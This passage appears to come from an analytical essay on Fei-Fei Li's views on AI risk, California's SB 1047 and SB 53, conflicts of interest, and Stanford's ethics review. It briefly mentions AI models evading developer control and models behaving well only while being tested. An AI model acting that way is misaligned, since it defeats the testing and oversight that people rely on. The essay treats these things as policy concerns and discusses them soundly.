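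The claim about distraction is partly psychological, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi set out their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about how much different risks concerned them.

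The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation stayed high. If extinction talk crowded out other worries, that concern should have fallen. Across the experiments, people were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks. But reading a few headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage, and nothing stopped the participants from saying they were concerned about everything. Legislatures, by contrast, have limited time and staff, and newspapers have limited space. Li was talking mainly about policy, so what lawmakers did matters more.

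### The bill she opposed and the law she influenced

California offers a partial test, and Li was involved. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to have a way to shut their models down completely. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe such as mass deaths. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill.

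Li opposed the bill in an essay for Fortune that August. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown rule would scare programmers away from open-source projects that might suddenly disappear. She said this would hurt universities that depend on open models. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Her objection to the shutdown rule was weaker by then, because Wiener had already narrowed the rule to models still under the developer's control.

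Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In the month before, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including measures against deepfakes and misinformation. So a long fight over catastrophic risk didn't stop California from legislating on present harms. The state might have passed more bills without that fight, but there is no sign of the large diversion that Li fears.

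On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help develop safeguards for advanced AI. She co-led a working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published a draft of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June.

The group wrote that policy should take account of risks nobody has yet observed. It noted that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. The group was unsure whether those who expect the most extreme risks are right, but wrote that if they are, doing nothing now would have very serious consequences. This is close to Russell's and Hinton's case for acting early, but it is in tension with the principles Li had published a month before the draft, in which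 she told policymakers to concentrate on AI as it is. Li was one of the group's three leaders, so the wording may not match her own view exactly.

The group's recommendations are more typical of Li. It recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that outsiders test their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report serious incidents. Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to include several of these, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 doesn't contain SB 1047's shutdown rule or its liability for catastrophes.

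Li's record is more careful than her remarks about science fiction. She opposed one way of regulating extreme risks, then helped design another. She also accepts that some things need strict control. At Ai4 in 2026, she compared AI with nuclear physics, where scientists publish openly but governments tightly restrict uranium.

### When the warnings came from the laboratories

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that the industry understands the potential risks but is going ahead anyway, according to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Within days, warnings from inside the industry had revived the argument over whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, PBS News reported in *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026).

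Executives had given such warnings before. Altman signed the 2023 statement, as did Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). But now Altman and Amodei were both calling for slower development of the most advanced models, and they were due to discuss AI safety at the UN Security Council on September 23. *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported these plans and also that Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that fears of an existential threat were a hoax and that development should continue at full speed.

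The calls to slow down make it harder to dismiss the warnings as advertising, because a real slowdown would cost these companies money. Gebru's and Ng's suspicion remains, since rules that slowed everyone could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Coxon's accusation is harder to explain as serving the companies' interests, because it was aimed at the industry.

Li told Bloomberg Television on the day of Trump's speech that any existential risk from AI depends in the end on how people choose to develop, govern and use it, as with electricity and steam engines, according to 凤凰网. She didn't call the risk science fiction. She wanted independent bodies and universities to set safety benchmarks, with government and industry sharing responsibility, because companies' tests of their own models are not enough. She had made a similar case in 2024, saying that most people trust ibuprofen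 without knowing how it works because public and private researchers have studied it.

Many people who fear extinction also want independent testing. It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails a test, or when it is capable enough to behave well only while someone is testing it. A government can keep an unsafe drug off the market while its maker looks for a better one. The equivalent for AI would be to hold back a model or stop training its successor, which is much of what people mean by slowing down.

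## The charge that the label is vague

Li wants independent bodies to test whether AI systems are safe. A similar test of whether a system is human-centered would first need a definition of the term. Some critics think it has too many meanings, others think nobody has thought hard enough about the "human" in it, and others think it mainly improves the reputation of whoever uses it.

### One label, several meanings

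The label has spread widely since Li's essay. By 2024 at least 27 universities had a laboratory, institute or research centre for human-centered AI. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 1,657 works on the subject, most of them from 2019 or later. IBM, Google and Microsoft use the idea, as do the G7, the World Bank and UNESCO. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, included it in AI principles that more than 50 countries have adopted.

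The 27 include Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. So the same label covers a centre founded out of fear of losing control of AI and Stanford's institute, whose founder thinks talk of extinction is a distraction.

Tara Capel and Margot Brereton, who mapped the research in 2023, found considerable ambiguity about what it means to design or evaluate AI in a human-centered way. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, sorts uses of the label into four themes. Some people mean that AI should support human skills without displacing them or violating anyone's rights. Some mean that a system should reflect human values, including transparency. Others judge a system by whether it does as well as a person. Still others mean studying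 AI with methods from psychology. Li's goals fit more than one theme, since enhancing people belongs to the first and her wish for more humanlike understanding is close to the third.

Suppose a hospital uses software that watches patients through cameras and calls a nurse when someone seems to be getting worse. Because the software does the watching, the nurse has more time to examine the patient and decide what to do. The software is human-centered in the sense of supporting people's skills, but if neither the nurse nor the patient can find out why the alarm went off, it isn't human-centered in the sense of being transparent.

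Now suppose the hospital compares the software with its staff. Nurses on their rounds notice 80 of every 100 patients who get worse, and the software notices 90. It has beaten the human benchmark, so it qualifies in that sense too. The manager then cuts the night shift from five nurses to three, and the software no longer supports the skills of the two who lost their jobs. (The psychological theme concerns how researchers study the software, so it can't tell us whether the product is good for anyone.)

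Guest would rather ask how a technology affects people's thinking in a particular use. She treats replacing their mental work as neutral, enhancing it as beneficial, and displacing it as harmful. An adult who knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator, but a child who starts with one may never learn to add. On the ward, an experienced nurse might notice more with the software, while a trainee who waits for the alarm might never learn the signs. Judging each use is more informative than giving the whole product one label, but Guest's categories aren't easy to apply. She classes an adult's use of a calculator as replacement in one place and as likely enhancement in another, and she allows the types to overlap.

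A defender can reply that many useful terms are broad. "Public health", for example, covers vaccines, sewers and advice about smoking. People who need something more exact can use Li's three goals, or Shneiderman's separate questions about automation and control. The EU's AI Act works this way. Its first article names human-centric AI as a purpose, and a later one requires makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee and stop them. A regulator can enforce that requirement without deciding what "human-centric" means.

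Policymakers often state only the purpose. According to *Human-centricity in AI governance*, they took the idea from human-centered design without rethinking it for government. A designer usually has a particular user in mind, such as the nurse. A government also has to think about the patient's family, the hospital that can't afford the software and the nurses who lose their jobs. So the reply works for people who say which version they mean, but not for a company that only calls its AI human-centered, because that company has promised nothing anyone could check.

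### Which human is at the center?

Even if everyone agreed to put people's needs first, they could still disagree about who counts and what people are like. One line of criticism draws on *The Order of Things* (1966), in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man", as something people both study and define themselves by, is a fairly recent invention. If the idea of the human keeps changing, we can't use it to decide which values are more human than others. People have often defined the human in ways that excluded others, as slave owners did. Augmentation might create another such division, between people who combine their abilities with AI and people who can't or won't.

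These critics also consider "machine-centered" AI a straw man, because people make AI for people and nobody claims otherwise. But designers can neglect people without believing they should. Boeing, for example, left its MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual.

The critics also see a contradiction in using human oversight to remove bias, since much of the bias in AI comes from the people who produced the data and designed the system. There is no contradiction, because the person who checks a system may not share the blind spots of the people who built it. But the choice of person matters, so the warning is fair.

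The Foucauldian critique would change rather little in practice, and it contains no procedure for a designer to follow. Its recommendations are to study technologies that societies restricted or banned, to be suspicious of systems that sort people into types, and to consider other species as well as our own.

*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) identifies five assumptions in prominent writing on the subject. Roughly, these are that people are much the same everywhere (universalism), separate individuals (individualism), users of tools (instrumentalism), minds whose attitudes are what matters (psychologism), and set apart from the rest of nature (exceptionalism). The paper takes its alternative from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political, something people lead by speaking and acting among others who differ from them.

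The Arendtian critique ends with a research programme and gives designers no instructions, but the hospital ward suggests what some could be. A team that thinks politically would ask nurses whether the alarms are clear, as a team focused on individual users would, but also who decided to install the cameras and whether nurses and patients could have refused. Mike Cooley asked such questions about factory machines in the 1980s. Other critics want communities to take part in designing AI, on the principle of "maximum feasible participation" from the American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. Landay's advice to design for the user, the community and society together partly meets this demand, since designers would consider the community, but it would not give the community a vote.

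The best reply to this charge is that designers can't wait for a complete theory of human nature. People who disagree about it can still agree that a patient whose decline nobody notices has been harmed. This reply works for clear cases but helps less when both sides can appeal to people's needs. For example, a hospital may want cameras because they save lives, while a patient objects to being filmed in bed. Somebody then has to weigh safety against privacy, and the instruction to put humans at the center includes no method for doing that.

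### Who gains from the label

Any company can call a product human-centered, and anyone who objects to the phrase can seem to be against people. Some critics therefore regard the label as ethics-washing, which means using moral language to look responsible without changing much.

Stanford HAI faced a related complaint within days of its launch in 2019. It had said that the people who design AI must be "broadly representative of humanity", but Chad Loder, a technology executive, pointed out that none of the 121 faculty members on its website appeared to be Black. The institute had fallen short of its own standard, though the standard was specific enough for a critic to check. It soon added a Black philosopher to the list. Li herself had long complained about the field's lack of diversity, and in 2017 she co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces students from underrepresented groups to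 AI.

Google and OpenAI have helped fund the AI Index, which covers their own industry. That is a reason to look closely at which measures are included.

Li's own financial interests have grown much larger in the past two years. In early 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Its early investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, the California bill Li also opposed. In February 2026 the company raised $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, according to 张 (2026), in *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs*. AMD had also invested in an earlier round, according to its *Investing in World Labs*.

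On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. Li called AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, a great friend and an early investor in World Labs (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD expects the World Labs researchers to help it design hardware, software and systems around the needs of new models (Gibson, 2026, *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*). The deal closed on November 13, and Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to Su. Su said in a statement that AMD wants to supply the infrastructure for "the next era of super intelligence" (Evertiq, 2026, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*).

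AMD sells the processors that companies use to train and run AI, so a law that slowed the largest training runs would probably reduce its sales. As a founder, Li presumably received some of the nearly 15 million AMD shares that paid for World Labs. She therefore has a financial reason to prefer some answers about AI risk to others, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it affects what she thinks.

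Li's shares aren't evidence that she is wrong. The results of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would be the same if she owned none. The dates also don't fit a simple story in which money changed her mind. In 2019, five years before World Labs existed, she was already contrasting talk of Terminators with the field's lack of diversity. She was also more measured in September 2026, days before AMD announced the purchase, than in May 2024, soon after she co-founded the company.

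The conflict of interest matters most for claims that other people can't easily check, such as Li's judgment that extinction is far-fetched. Readers have reason to give that judgment less weight when it rests only on her authority, just as they should discount a laboratory's assurance that its own model is safe. When she gives an argument, they can assess it directly.

### A review that can hold back a grant

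The Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, is the institute's good answer to the charge that its principles have no consequences. Under the review's central rule, described in *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), researchers can't receive their grant money until they have completed the review. American universities already have boards that review the ethics of research, but these look mainly at risks to the people who take part in a study. Debra Satz, a Stanford philosopher, remarked in an email about a rejected grant that this left out risks to society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that the comment stayed with him until he turned it into the proposal that led to the review.

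Stanford HAI (2024) describes the procedure in a letter to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research. Applicants submit a statement of ethical and social risks with their proposal, explaining what could go wrong, who might suffer and what they will do about it. A template includes questions to help them, such as whose interests the project excludes and what would happen if the tool malfunctioned in use.

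A panel from several disciplines then reads the statement. Its members judge whether the remedies are adequate, ask for missing details and add risks the researchers overlooked. The researchers respond by revising the project or their commitments, sometimes more than once. If no feasible remedy is enough, the panel tells the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder.

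One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While preparing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the same tool to find poisons. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. That led the review's staff to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

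The letter also gives a hypothetical case that bears directly on Li's second goal. Researchers building software to advise doctors recognise that doctors might trust it too much, so they propose to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgment. Stanford's own review panel might answer that the principle is insufficient on its own, and ask how the design applies it. Critics of the label make much the same objection.

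By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The other three of the seven most common risks were errors by the tool, errors by its users and the exclusion of affected communities. Job loss is not on that list, despite Li's second goal, and neither is loss of control.

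The published evaluation is encouraging but limited. In surveys and interviews for *ESR* (2021), 58% of the researchers who had dealt with the review felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to submit future projects to it. This suggests that the review has some effect, but these are the opinions of people who depend on the programme for money, and a changed design isn't necessarily a safer one. Finding out whether the review reduces harm would require following the projects for years and comparing them with similar ones that skipped it. It would also help to know how often the panel advises against a project, a figure the letter doesn't include.

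So Stanford HAI requires researchers to address AI's effects on people, at least when they seek its grants. The label plays a small part in this, since a university that had never heard of human-centered AI could ask the same questions and withhold the same money. A company that uses the label could similarly delay each product release until an outside panel had reviewed the risks, and publish the panel's comments.
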